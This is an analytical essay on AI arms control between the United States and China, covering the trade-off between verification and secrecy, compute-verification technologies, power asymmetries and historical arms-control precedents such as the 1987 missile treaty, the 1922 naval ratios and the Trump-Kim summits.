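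Monitoring that is strong enough to deter cheating can expose more than a state will accept. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, and let *m* be the chance that monitoring catches a breach in time. A state that cheats gains 6 if undetected and loses 4 if caught, so it has no incentive to cheat when 4*m* ≥ 6(1 − *m*), or *m* ≥ 0.6. Suppose also that monitoring at level *m* exposes secrets worth 20*m* to the inspected state. At 0.6 the state would lose 12, more than the 10 it gains from restraint, so it refuses. It could accept monitoring up to 0.5, but at that level it would still have an incentive to cheat.

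If a new method of inspection exposes only half as much, the harm from exposure falls to 6 and the deal is worth 4 to the state. Any reduction of more than a sixth would have made the deal worthwhile. But a method that hides secrets may also miss breaches, and inspectors would then have to examine more to have the same chance of catching one. If the new method were only 60% as good at detecting breaches as the old one, the harm would rise from 6 to 10 and the deal would be worth nothing to the state.

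Negotiators could also choose a limit that needs less monitoring. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. If a looser limit on AI reduced the gain from cheating from 6 to 3, a monitoring level of about 0.43 would be enough, and the state would lose 8.6 under the old method. The deal would survive if the looser limit were still worth more than 8.6 to the state.

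### Iraq, battleships and mobile missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. Almost all the visits he obstructed involved his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, or the security office that both concealed his weapons programmes and protected him personally. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

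Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Talks on armies and air forces failed because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to military use, and only intrusive inspections could have reassured the other side. British ministers feared that inspectors would discover how few war supplies Britain had, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". They worried that France, as well as possible enemies, would learn of it, because France relied on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

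The treaty on intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. These missiles were mobile and could be hidden from satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections, but later decided it couldn't accept them itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radar. In the second round it asked for close monitoring of only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both governments knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged the sensor revealed enough.

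### Other explanations for failed deals

Some scholars begin with what states want from arms control rather than how they verify it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments also use negotiations to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so this motive alone doesn't rule out deals. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, treats the Cold War agreements as part of an effort by the two superpowers to contain challenges to their dominance. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that scholars should explain why adversaries negotiate at all before they ask how a deal could be enforced. These arguments suggest that solving the trade-off might not produce an agreement, though they don't show that it is unimportant.

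The historical evidence also has weaknesses. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on officials' statements to judge how severe the trade-off was, and officials can exaggerate the danger of inspections when they have other reasons to oppose a deal. Soviet political leaders, for example, concluded that their generals were mostly protecting their bureaucracy and hiding incompetence. Iraq is a doubtful case because from 1998 American law called for Saddam's removal, so even perfect inspections might not have satisfied Washington.

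In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and offers an explanation for their timing. A state that is nearly certain its rival will cheat has little reason to set up monitoring. But if political upheaval in the rival country makes its intentions less certain, cooperation may be worth the risk, provided the monitoring is intrusive. The 1987 treaty fits this pattern, because American officials were unsure what Gorbachev's new leadership wanted and Soviet officials were watching Reagan lose support at home.

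### Where AI falls on two scales

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rated 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how much monitoring a deal needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which affects how much the monitoring would reveal.

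Nuclear technology does badly on the first scale, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But it has few uses and usually sits apart from other military activity, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are the opposite case, since shipyards hold many secrets but intelligence services can recognise a battleship without entering the shipyard. Technologies that do badly on both scales, including drones, cyber weapons and, since about 1970, satellites, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone. The only agreement they found in this zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

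Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall into the dead zone too. But they studied complete weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components such as microprocessors. The parts of AI also differ enough from one another to be considered separately.

| Part of AI | Can outsiders tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | Likely trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | They can count large groups, but can't see what the chips compute | Very widely, though the largest groups occupy a limited number of sites | Moderate for counting chips, severe for checking their work |
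| Model weights | No, since one file can help with ordinary programming or a cyberattack | Widely, because companies and ministries can share one model | Severe, because a copy is as good as the original |
| Training methods | No, since the same method improves civilian and military models | In most of a developer's models | Severe, because an inspector can't forget an idea |
| Military systems | Often for the vehicle or missile, rarely for its software | Increasingly throughout the armed forces | Milder for hardware, severe for software |

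Weights and training methods are unusual because inspecting them reveals the secret itself. An inspector who copies a model's weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a nuclear inspector who examines a warhead still needs uranium or plutonium, a factory and years of work to make one. Counting chips reveals much less, so rival states may accept a limit on the number of chips even if they reject a limit on how the chips are used.

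Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states could regulate behaviour instead of possession. A rule against using AI to attack power grids, for example, wouldn't require anyone to examine a model, but the other side could respond only after an attack.

### Inspection equipment both sides can trust

Engineers are trying to reduce what inspections reveal with devices that examine secret data but report only whether the owner has followed the rules. The owner fears that such a device will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a special processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could confirm how much training the chip had done, or enforce a limit on it, but several technical problems remain unsolved.

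Rival governments would also have to trust the processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers vetting an existing design, developing a new one together, or using redundant designs from the two sides. With redundant designs, each government could rely on an alarm from its own device. But the owner would then have two devices that might leak instead of one, so both sides would need to control everything that left the site.

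*If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post, argues that chips trusted by both sides are probably unachievable, but that adversaries can accept physical inspection. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) offers a design that doesn't need such chips. Taps record the data moving through the network, and the owner declares what computation produced it. Each government then supplies computers that it trusts, which repeat the declared work and compare the results. The inspector's computers would handle secret data, so guards and control over what information leaves are essential.

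*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot of this approach with network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm was still building the pilot.

### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, apply this to tests of language models. The developer first sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer runs the test and returns the score, with a proof that the committed model produced it.

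The main operations in such a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor could check the result in under half a second. These timings leave out some of the work a complete proof would require, and the most capable models are far larger.

The proof covers the finished model but not its training, which Liang and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive" to prove at this scale. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) makes proofs about a finished model more manageable by proving each layer separately, but it discusses a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters and doesn't cover training.

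These proofs still reveal some information. In Liang and colleagues' design, the auditor knows the model's architecture, which leading developers often keep secret, and a rival can learn from the score how capable the model is.

### Security features in the chips

Some chips already have features that could help. In confidential computing, a chip encrypts the data it is working on, so even the data centre's operator can't read it. The chip also signs a statement of what software it has loaded, which a remote customer can check. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that this signature ultimately depends on the manufacturer.

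That is reasonable for a bank renting computers, but less so for rival states. China would have to trust Nvidia, an American company, not to help Washington read its data. The United States would have to trust chips that the Chinese government could take apart. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large models on such hardware, does not cover physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections or swapping the chips, which a state that owned the data centre could easily attempt.

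Tamper-evident enclosures and seals are meant to expose this kind of interference, but nobody has shown that they would work against a state that had years to practise defeating them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. Such inspections would help detect cheating, but they would also reveal much of what the technology was supposed to keep secret.

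### Neutral facilities

States could also move the sensitive work to a facility that neither side controls alone. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both governments have verified and that can run private computations. A developer would send encrypted records there, and the computers would check them and release only an agreed result. Baker and colleagues recommend smaller clusters that both sides can secure, but they list the construction of these clusters as one of the unsolved tasks.

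Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on private data without revealing the data to each other. This is evidence that the software can work, but the organisations were cooperating and did not face a rival's intelligence service trying to gain physical access.

In principle, a neutral international body could see everything and report only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn, however, that a state may doubt the body's impartiality or expect its rival to infiltrate it, as reportedly happened with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

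### Lessons from warhead inspections

Nuclear scientists have worked on this problem for decades. The radiation from a warhead can show that it contains plutonium, but a full measurement also reveals details of its design. An information barrier is a set of electronics between the detector and the inspector that reduces the measurement to a simple answer, such as a green or red light. Some systems check for attributes such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

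In 2000, American scientists demonstrated an attribute system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos, using a classified weapon component. Britain and Norway later jointly developed a prototype information barrier. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge method in which the detector never records the secret. The warhead's owner preloads the detector with the reverse of a genuine warhead's pattern, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform result and a fake leaves a visible difference. Researchers have tested the method on metal objects instead of warheads.

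The barriers raised the same question of who should build the equipment. One solution is for the owner to build several supposedly identical devices and let the inspectors choose some at random to dismantle. If the owner rigged five out of ten and the inspectors took apart three, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one rigged device, assuming they could recognise it. Designers of AI equipment could use the same procedure.

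No treaty has yet used an information barrier to count warheads, partly because the main treaties limited missiles and launchers instead. AI inspectors would have a harder task in some respects. A warhead stays the same during an inspection, and the inspector asks one question about it. A data centre may run thousands of different jobs in a month on software that changes every week. But inspectors can repeat a computation and compare the results, which they can't do with a bomb.

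### What leaders can change

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to accept any necessary means of checking, but the two governments kept arguing about inspections until the last stages of negotiating the 1987 treaty. Vaynman writes that Reagan's advisers met the president in a Miami hotel room that September to ask how much verification the treaty should include. Experts could describe what Soviet inspectors might learn, but Reagan had to decide how much of that risk to accept. Gorbachev made a similar decision when he overruled his generals. The trade-off remained, but both leaders accepted some exposure that their officials had resisted.

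Leaders can also order their governments to develop inspection equipment together. They could do this before agreeing on any limit, since testing a network tap or a sealed enclosure on a few unimportant chips would expose very little. A joint project would need money, permission for scientists to meet, and probably exemptions from export controls. Officials would struggle to grant these on their own. The project might still fail, and either government could use it to study the other's security methods.

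Reassurance has much less effect on the harm from exposure. A leader may sincerely promise that his government won't exploit what its inspectors learn, but the promise may not hold. If the agreement later collapses, the inspected state can resume the training runs it gave up, but its rival will still know what the inspectors saw.

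## What unequal power does to the bargain

A state that leads in AI has more secrets for inspectors to expose than its rival, and more to lose if restraint gives the rival time to catch up. The trailing state worries that an agreement will keep it in second place for good. Two leaders may trust each other and accept the same methods of checking, yet fail to agree because one dislikes where the deal would leave his country in five years.

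### Four inequalities between the United States and China

The two countries differ in the ability of their AI models, in chips and compute, in wider military power, and in openness to outsiders. A country's models determine what it can do with AI now, while its chips largely determine how fast it could move if an agreement collapsed. Military power gives it other threats to make and other things to trade. Openness affects how much its rival can learn without sending an inspector.

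The American lead is widest in chips. PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. 'leading China by a lot' in AI?* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who sees a "really big difference" in the quality and quantity of chips each country can make. China has advantages in electricity generation and skilled workers. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's annual AI report, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counts 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones.

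Chinese companies rent some of their compute abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that these rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Washington can regulate much of that supply because the best chips are American designs.

A cap on training runs would affect rivals unequally because one has more compute than the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max about 1.5 × 10²⁵, though it labels both figures speculative. A ceiling of 10²⁶ would have ruled out the American model and allowed Alibaba to make its runs more than six times as large.

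The United States is more open than China about its politics but less open about its AI models. American export rules, congressional hearings and corporate scandals are public, while the Chinese government discloses much less. But many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which anyone, including a foreign analyst, can download and test. The leading American companies keep theirs secret.

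### How large the gap in AI is

American companies have made every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI, judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind.

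By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as having "closed almost completely". Business Today (2026) reports Stanford's figure for March 2026, when the best model from the American company Anthropic led by 2.7%.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a lead in months and a lead in scores are different quantities. If the best score rises by 4% a year, for example, a lead of 2.7% equals about eight months. But Stanford also found that the two countries had swapped the lead several times since early 2025, which doesn't happen in Epoch's index, so the result evidently depends on the choice of tests.

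Other estimates measure the gap between open models, whose weights are published, and closed ones. Epoch AI puts it at an average of four months since January 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute put it at four to eight months in a December 2025 report. These figures are only a rough guide to China's position, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

Politicians and executives disagree more widely. PolitiFact records that Trump claimed in January 2026 to be leading China "by a lot", although his AI adviser, David Sacks, had estimated the previous June that the gap was three to six months. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated six months. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, said China was "nanoseconds" behind. Huang wanted permission to sell more chips to China, and a tiny American lead would make export controls look less useful. CAISI is part of the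 US government, which would be a party to the bargain, so Chinese officials may discount its figure too.

All the measurements miss models that companies or intelligence services have not released, so the two leaders could disagree in good faith about the size of the gap.

### Why a shift in power can block a deal

In 1995 James Fearon asked why states fight wars that both sides would be better off avoiding. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break or reopen it. A state that expects to grow weaker may fight now, even if its rival offers good terms, because nothing obliges the rival to keep offering them once it is stronger. Robert Powell extended the argument in 2006, showing that bargaining breaks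 down when power would shift so far and so fast that the weakening state loses more by waiting than the two sides save by not fighting.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to two states together, and racing carries a 20% risk of a disaster in which both lose everything. Racing then has an expected value of 80. If the leader can expect 70% of that and the follower 30%, racing is worth 56 to the leader and 24 to the follower. If restraint reduces the risk to 5%, the two states have 95 to divide.

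| Outcome | Risk of disaster | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | 56 | 24 |
| Restraint freezes the lead at 70:30 | 5% | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| Restraint lets the follower draw level | 5% | 47.5 | 47.5 |

If restraint freezes the lead, both states gain. If it lets the follower catch up, the leader gets 8.5 less than it would by racing and refuses, even though the two states together would be 15 better off. The leader needs at least 56 of the 95 available under restraint, or 59%. It could accept an 11-point drop in its percentage share, but not the 20-point drop that would result if the follower caught up.

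The follower could offer to make up the difference. After drawing level it would have 47.5, and if it handed over 8.5 it would still have 39, much more than the 24 it gets by racing. But the leader would have no way to collect a payment promised for later. Inspectors would not help, because the follower would have grown stronger without breaking the agreement's limits.

The result depends on what the leading state believes about the race. If it put the risk of disaster at a third, it would value racing at only 46.7 and would accept an equal split. A leading state with a narrow advantage of 55:45 would value racing at 44 and would also accept one. Disagreement about the size of the American lead therefore matters, because a president who believed the gap was nearly closed might tolerate parity, while one who believed it was huge might refuse to consider it. But nobody knows how to convert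 a seven-month lead into a share of the benefits, and that share may be close to nothing or close to everything.

### The fear of being locked in second place

The follower has a similar problem with a frozen lead. If it expects to draw level by continuing to race, racing is worth half of 80 to it, or 40. Restraint with a 70:30 split is worth only 28.5, so it refuses.

If the leader still expects to keep its 70% in a race, no division will satisfy both states. The leader wants at least 56 and the follower at least 40, for a total of 96, but restraint produces only 95. There would be room for a deal if both states held either one of these beliefs, but the deal fails because both expect to do well in the same race.

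A summit could help by letting the leaders compare their expectations, but each has a reason to exaggerate. The country that is behind gets better terms if it seems to be catching up, and the country that is ahead gets better terms if its lead seems large. Tests that both governments had run on both countries' models would be more convincing than either leader's assurance.

### What Washington and Beijing said and did in 2026

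Trump's remarks before and after the September summit in Washington closely match the leader's reasoning. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, according to News' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes a post he wrote before the talks, saying he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

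On 26 September, as the summit ended, Trump rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He also compared fears about AI to several "hoaxes".

That comparison may be a greater obstacle than the lead itself. If a president thinks racing is no more dangerous than restraint, he will see no gain from a deal, however it is divided. But Trump has not been consistent on this. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, while opposing any "globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

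American chip policy is consistent with his remarks. On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give such companies access to more than a set amount of processing power. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies from several other countries. Separately, exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

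The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Washington is therefore trying to keep Chinese companies' rented computing far below the level at which a joint ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would have any effect.

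The timing suggests a bargaining move. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes punitive action on technology before such meetings. Domestic politics explains the timing at least as well. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was also under pressure for acting too slowly.

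Xi's public position suits a country that is behind in AI. In Washington he said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Global Times' *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). He also called for human control of the technology. In July he had warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". Beijing has also criticised American export controls, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'*.

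A state that is behind gains from sharing, and from limits that hold back the leading state first. Xi's concern about safety may still be sincere, because a government can want AI to be safe and also want to catch up. But the Xinhua account of his remarks in Washington contains no offer to limit Chinese models. ABP Live's *Trump Hails 'Very Productive' Talks With Xi Jinping, Says 'Tremendous Things' Ahead* reports that both presidents had resisted calls from parts of the American industry to slow down.

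### China's refusal of nuclear limits

China's position on nuclear weapons shows the follower's fear more clearly, because warheads are easier to count. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a new agreement that includes China.

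A freeze would leave the United States with about eight times as many warheads as China. If both halved their arsenals, the ratio would stay the same, and China's remaining 310 warheads would be easier to destroy in a first strike. An equal limit of 1,000 would favor China, since the United States would have to give up four-fifths of its warheads while China could add 380.

China has declined to join such talks since 2019. In August 2025 its foreign ministry said Chinese and American nuclear forces were "not at the same level at all" and that the states with the largest arsenals should disarm first, as The Telegraph India's *China says trilateral nuclear disarmament talks with US, Russia 'unreasonable'* reports. Trump had just given the American motive for including China, saying "China is way behind, but they'll catch us in five years," as quoted in TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call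 to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*.

That forecast is doubtful for warheads. SIPRI estimates that even if China has more than 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile, according to Defence Industry Europe. But it could have as many intercontinental missiles as either country by then. The two governments can therefore choose different measures to show that China is far behind or about to catch up, as they can with AI.

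In Shenzhen, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China has also proposed that the nuclear powers promise not to use the weapons first. Abolition would end the inequality, but it is so distant that China gives up nothing now by calling for it. Neither proposal would hold China at 620 warheads while its rivals kept thousands.

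### Singapore, June 2018

Trump's meetings with Kim Jong Un tested informal summitry between much more unequal states. They were the first between a sitting American president and a leader of North Korea. In 2017 North Korea tested its most powerful nuclear device and missiles that could reach the American mainland. On 8 March 2018 South Korean envoys brought Trump an invitation from Kim, and Trump accepted on the spot, before his officials had discussed any terms with the North Koreans.

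Preparations were brief and erratic. On 24 May, North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site in front of foreign journalists, but invited no technical inspectors. Trump cancelled the summit the same day and revived it a week later. Officials from both sides worked until the night before the meeting on a joint statement for the leaders to sign. They could not settle what North Korea would give up or when, which a prepared arms agreement would have specified.

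On 12 June they talked for about 40 minutes with only interpreters present, then met with their advisers and signed the statement. They promised new relations between the two countries, efforts to build a lasting peace, and the recovery of soldiers' remains from the Korean War. North Korea committed itself "to work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The statement did not define that phrase or mention inspections, a list of weapons or a timetable. Washington took the phrase to mean North Korea would disarm. In December, North Korea's state news agency said it also meant removing the American nuclear threat to the North.

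Trump made his most concrete concession after the signing. He told reporters that he would stop the American military exercises with South Korea, which he called "war games" and "very provocative". The South Korean government said it needed to find out what he meant, and the American command in Korea said it had received no new orders. The allies then suspended the large exercise they had planned for August.

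Kim had already announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April, so the suspension of military exercises, which critics saw as a gift, was in effect half of an informal exchange. Neither step needed inspectors, because seismometers and radar would reveal a test and nobody can hide a major military exercise. North Korea did not test another long-range missile until 2022. The exchange slowed one part of its programme, but North Korea could still produce material for warheads.

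### Hanoi, February 2019

The American envoy, Stephen Biegun, had little chance to fill the gaps in the statement. North Korea did not give him a regular counterpart until January 2019. By American accounts, the North Korean officials could discuss matters such as liaison offices, but they left the future of the nuclear programme to Kim.

Kim and Trump met in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February. Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, North Korea's best-known nuclear complex, which has produced plutonium and enriched uranium. In return he wanted relief from the main economic sanctions the UN Security Council had imposed in 2016 and 2017. His foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said afterwards that this was only partial relief, affecting 5 of 11 resolutions, and that American experts could have watched the dismantling. Trump said the North Koreans had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety".

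Both descriptions had some basis. The five resolutions were fewer than half of the total, but they did most of the economic damage because they restricted exports of coal, textiles and seafood and imports of oil. The value of Yongbyon was also uncertain. American intelligence believed that North Korea also enriched uranium elsewhere, and the offer did not include the warheads and missiles the country had already built.

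Trump asked for more and gave Kim a paper that called for North Korea to surrender its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel. Kim did not improve his offer enough to satisfy Trump. They abandoned a planned lunch and signing ceremony, and Trump told reporters that "sometimes you have to walk". Trump and Kim met briefly at the Korean border in June. Their officials resumed talks in Stockholm in October, but the North Koreans broke them off within a day.

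The commitment problem was severe on both sides, because each leader had reason to think his own concession would be harder to take back than the other's. If Kim disarmed, he would be at the mercy of future American presidents, who could impose new sanctions or threaten to attack. If the Security Council lifted its sanctions, China or Russia could veto their return, and Kim would still have his warheads.

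Better preparation might not have produced an agreement, but officials with authority to discuss weapons could have discovered the gap weeks earlier. They might then have matched Yongbyon with a smaller package of sanctions relief. If no such package existed, the leaders could have stayed at home and avoided a public failure.

### Whether the weaker side gains by attending

Critics of the Singapore summit often objected that Kim won simply by appearing beside an American president. His standing did rise quickly. He met no foreign head of state from taking power in 2011 until March 2018, but by the end of June 2019 he had met Xi five times, as well as the presidents of South Korea, the United States and Russia. Xi first received him less than three weeks after Trump accepted the invitation, which suggests that even the prospect of the summit made Kim more important to his neighbours, though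 his new missiles had also given them reasons to take him seriously.

This gain in status did not bring him the sanctions relief he wanted. The United States also gave up little in material terms, and earlier presidents had not stopped North Korea's programme by refusing to meet its leaders. The objection is stronger as advice on timing. The weaker side gains its status when the meeting happens, so the stronger side can't make that reward depend on what happens there.

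China has less to gain this way, because other governments already treat it as a great power. Putin, who faces an International Criminal Court arrest warrant, may have gained more in Shenzhen. The New Indian Express reported that he, Trump and Xi jointly criticised the court after about 70 minutes of talks.

### The unequal ratios of 1922

The naval powers agreed on openly unequal limits at a conference in Washington that began in November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the conference with a plan that named the ships each country should scrap. American naval officers had worked out the figures beforehand, and the delegations negotiated over them for twelve weeks with their own experts present.

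The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. Japanese naval officers had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but their government accepted 60%. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

Japan could not have won a shipbuilding race against the United States, which had a much larger economy. American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to, so Hughes could wait. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Their fleets would have had to fight Japan far from their main bases, which made Japan's smaller fleet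 stronger in its own waters.

The ratio removed the leaders' fear that Japan would draw level while keeping to the treaty, but Japan still resented its lower place, which many naval officers considered humiliating. The competition also moved to cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

A ratio for AI would be harder to maintain than one for battleships. Two governments could agree to hold chips in a ratio of 5 to 3, but the one with fewer chips could still catch up if its software improved faster, and neither side would easily see that happening.

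### Ways to bridge the gap

An unequal limit can work if both sides prefer it to racing. In the numerical example, any agreement that gives the leader between 59% and 75% of the benefits meets this condition if both sides expect a race to end at 70:30. The leader will usually want a ratio, which preserves its advantage, while the follower will prefer an equal ceiling, which it may take years to reach.

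A side payment can compensate whichever state the limit hurts. The payment has to come early, as with Japan's guarantee in the Pacific, because a state that has already gained can refuse to make it. Trade concessions are useful here because they needn't alter the balance in AI. Chinese purchases of American farm products, which Trump wanted to discuss in Shenzhen, would not make American models better.

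Chips are probably what China would value most in an American offer, but selling them would change the balance that the two sides were bargaining over. If American sales moved the division from 70:30 to 55:45, restraint would be worth 52 to the United States, less than the 56 it expected from racing. ABP Live reported that Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, told reporters in September that the most advanced chips were "the crown jewels of American technology" and were not part of the talks.

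China also has reason to doubt that access would last. PolitiFact reports that the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its second most powerful chips in January 2026, and the November rule tightened other controls ten months later. Chinese negotiators might therefore accept a delivery of chips in exchange for restraint, but a promise of future deliveries would be worth much less to them.

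Phased steps divide a dangerous shift into smaller ones. A leader who would refuse to lose 20 percentage points at once might accept four losses of 5 points, with compensation before each. If the follower stopped providing compensation, the leader could stop too. But the leader would have to receive at least 8.5 in total before the last step, because the follower would have no reason to provide more afterwards. North Korea favoured a phased approach in Hanoi, but the two sides could not agree on what it should receive for its first step.

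Some advocates of talks argue that a confident leader can make generous concessions, and the example partly supports them. The leader gains from restraint as long as it keeps at least 84% of the share it would have won by racing, so it can give up 14 percentage points at 90:10, compared with 11 at 70:30 and 9 at 55:45. But the leader at 90:10 is also the furthest from accepting parity, because it would have to give up 40 points before its rival drew level.

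The opposing view is that a confident leader has no reason to concede anything. Trump cited the American lead as his reason not to open up, but he still agreed to an incident channel at the September summit, which CBS News describes as producing no major breakthroughs. Such a channel does not help China catch up, so his agreement is consistent with either view.

A leading state that expects to lose its advantage has a stronger reason to negotiate, because it can get better terms before its rival catches up. Hughes was in this position in 1921, since Congress was unlikely to pay for the fleet that would have put the United States clearly ahead. Trump has warned that China would catch up in nuclear weapons within five years and has pressed for limits on those weapons, which fits this pattern. On AI, he has said that the United States is leading by a lot and will stay ahead, which gives him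 little reason to hurry.

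## What American and Chinese leaders have agreed on AI since 2024

Biden and Xi discussed AI in Lima in 2024. Trump was confident in the American lead but still discussed AI with Xi at all three of their summits in 2026. By late November 2026 the two governments had announced a pledge on nuclear weapons, an incident channel and a series of official talks on AI. The American Treasury Secretary had also described an unwritten understanding on military AI. None of these limits what either country may build, and none includes a way to check compliance. Officials prepared parts of most of the leaders' meetings, so a summit could be prepared on one subject and unstructured on another.

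### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, these were the first formal talks between the two countries on the subject and probably didn't touch on decisions about nuclear weapons. The Americans raised what they considered China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The delegations made no pledges, published no joint text and set up no channel for further talks, and they did not meet again before Biden left office.

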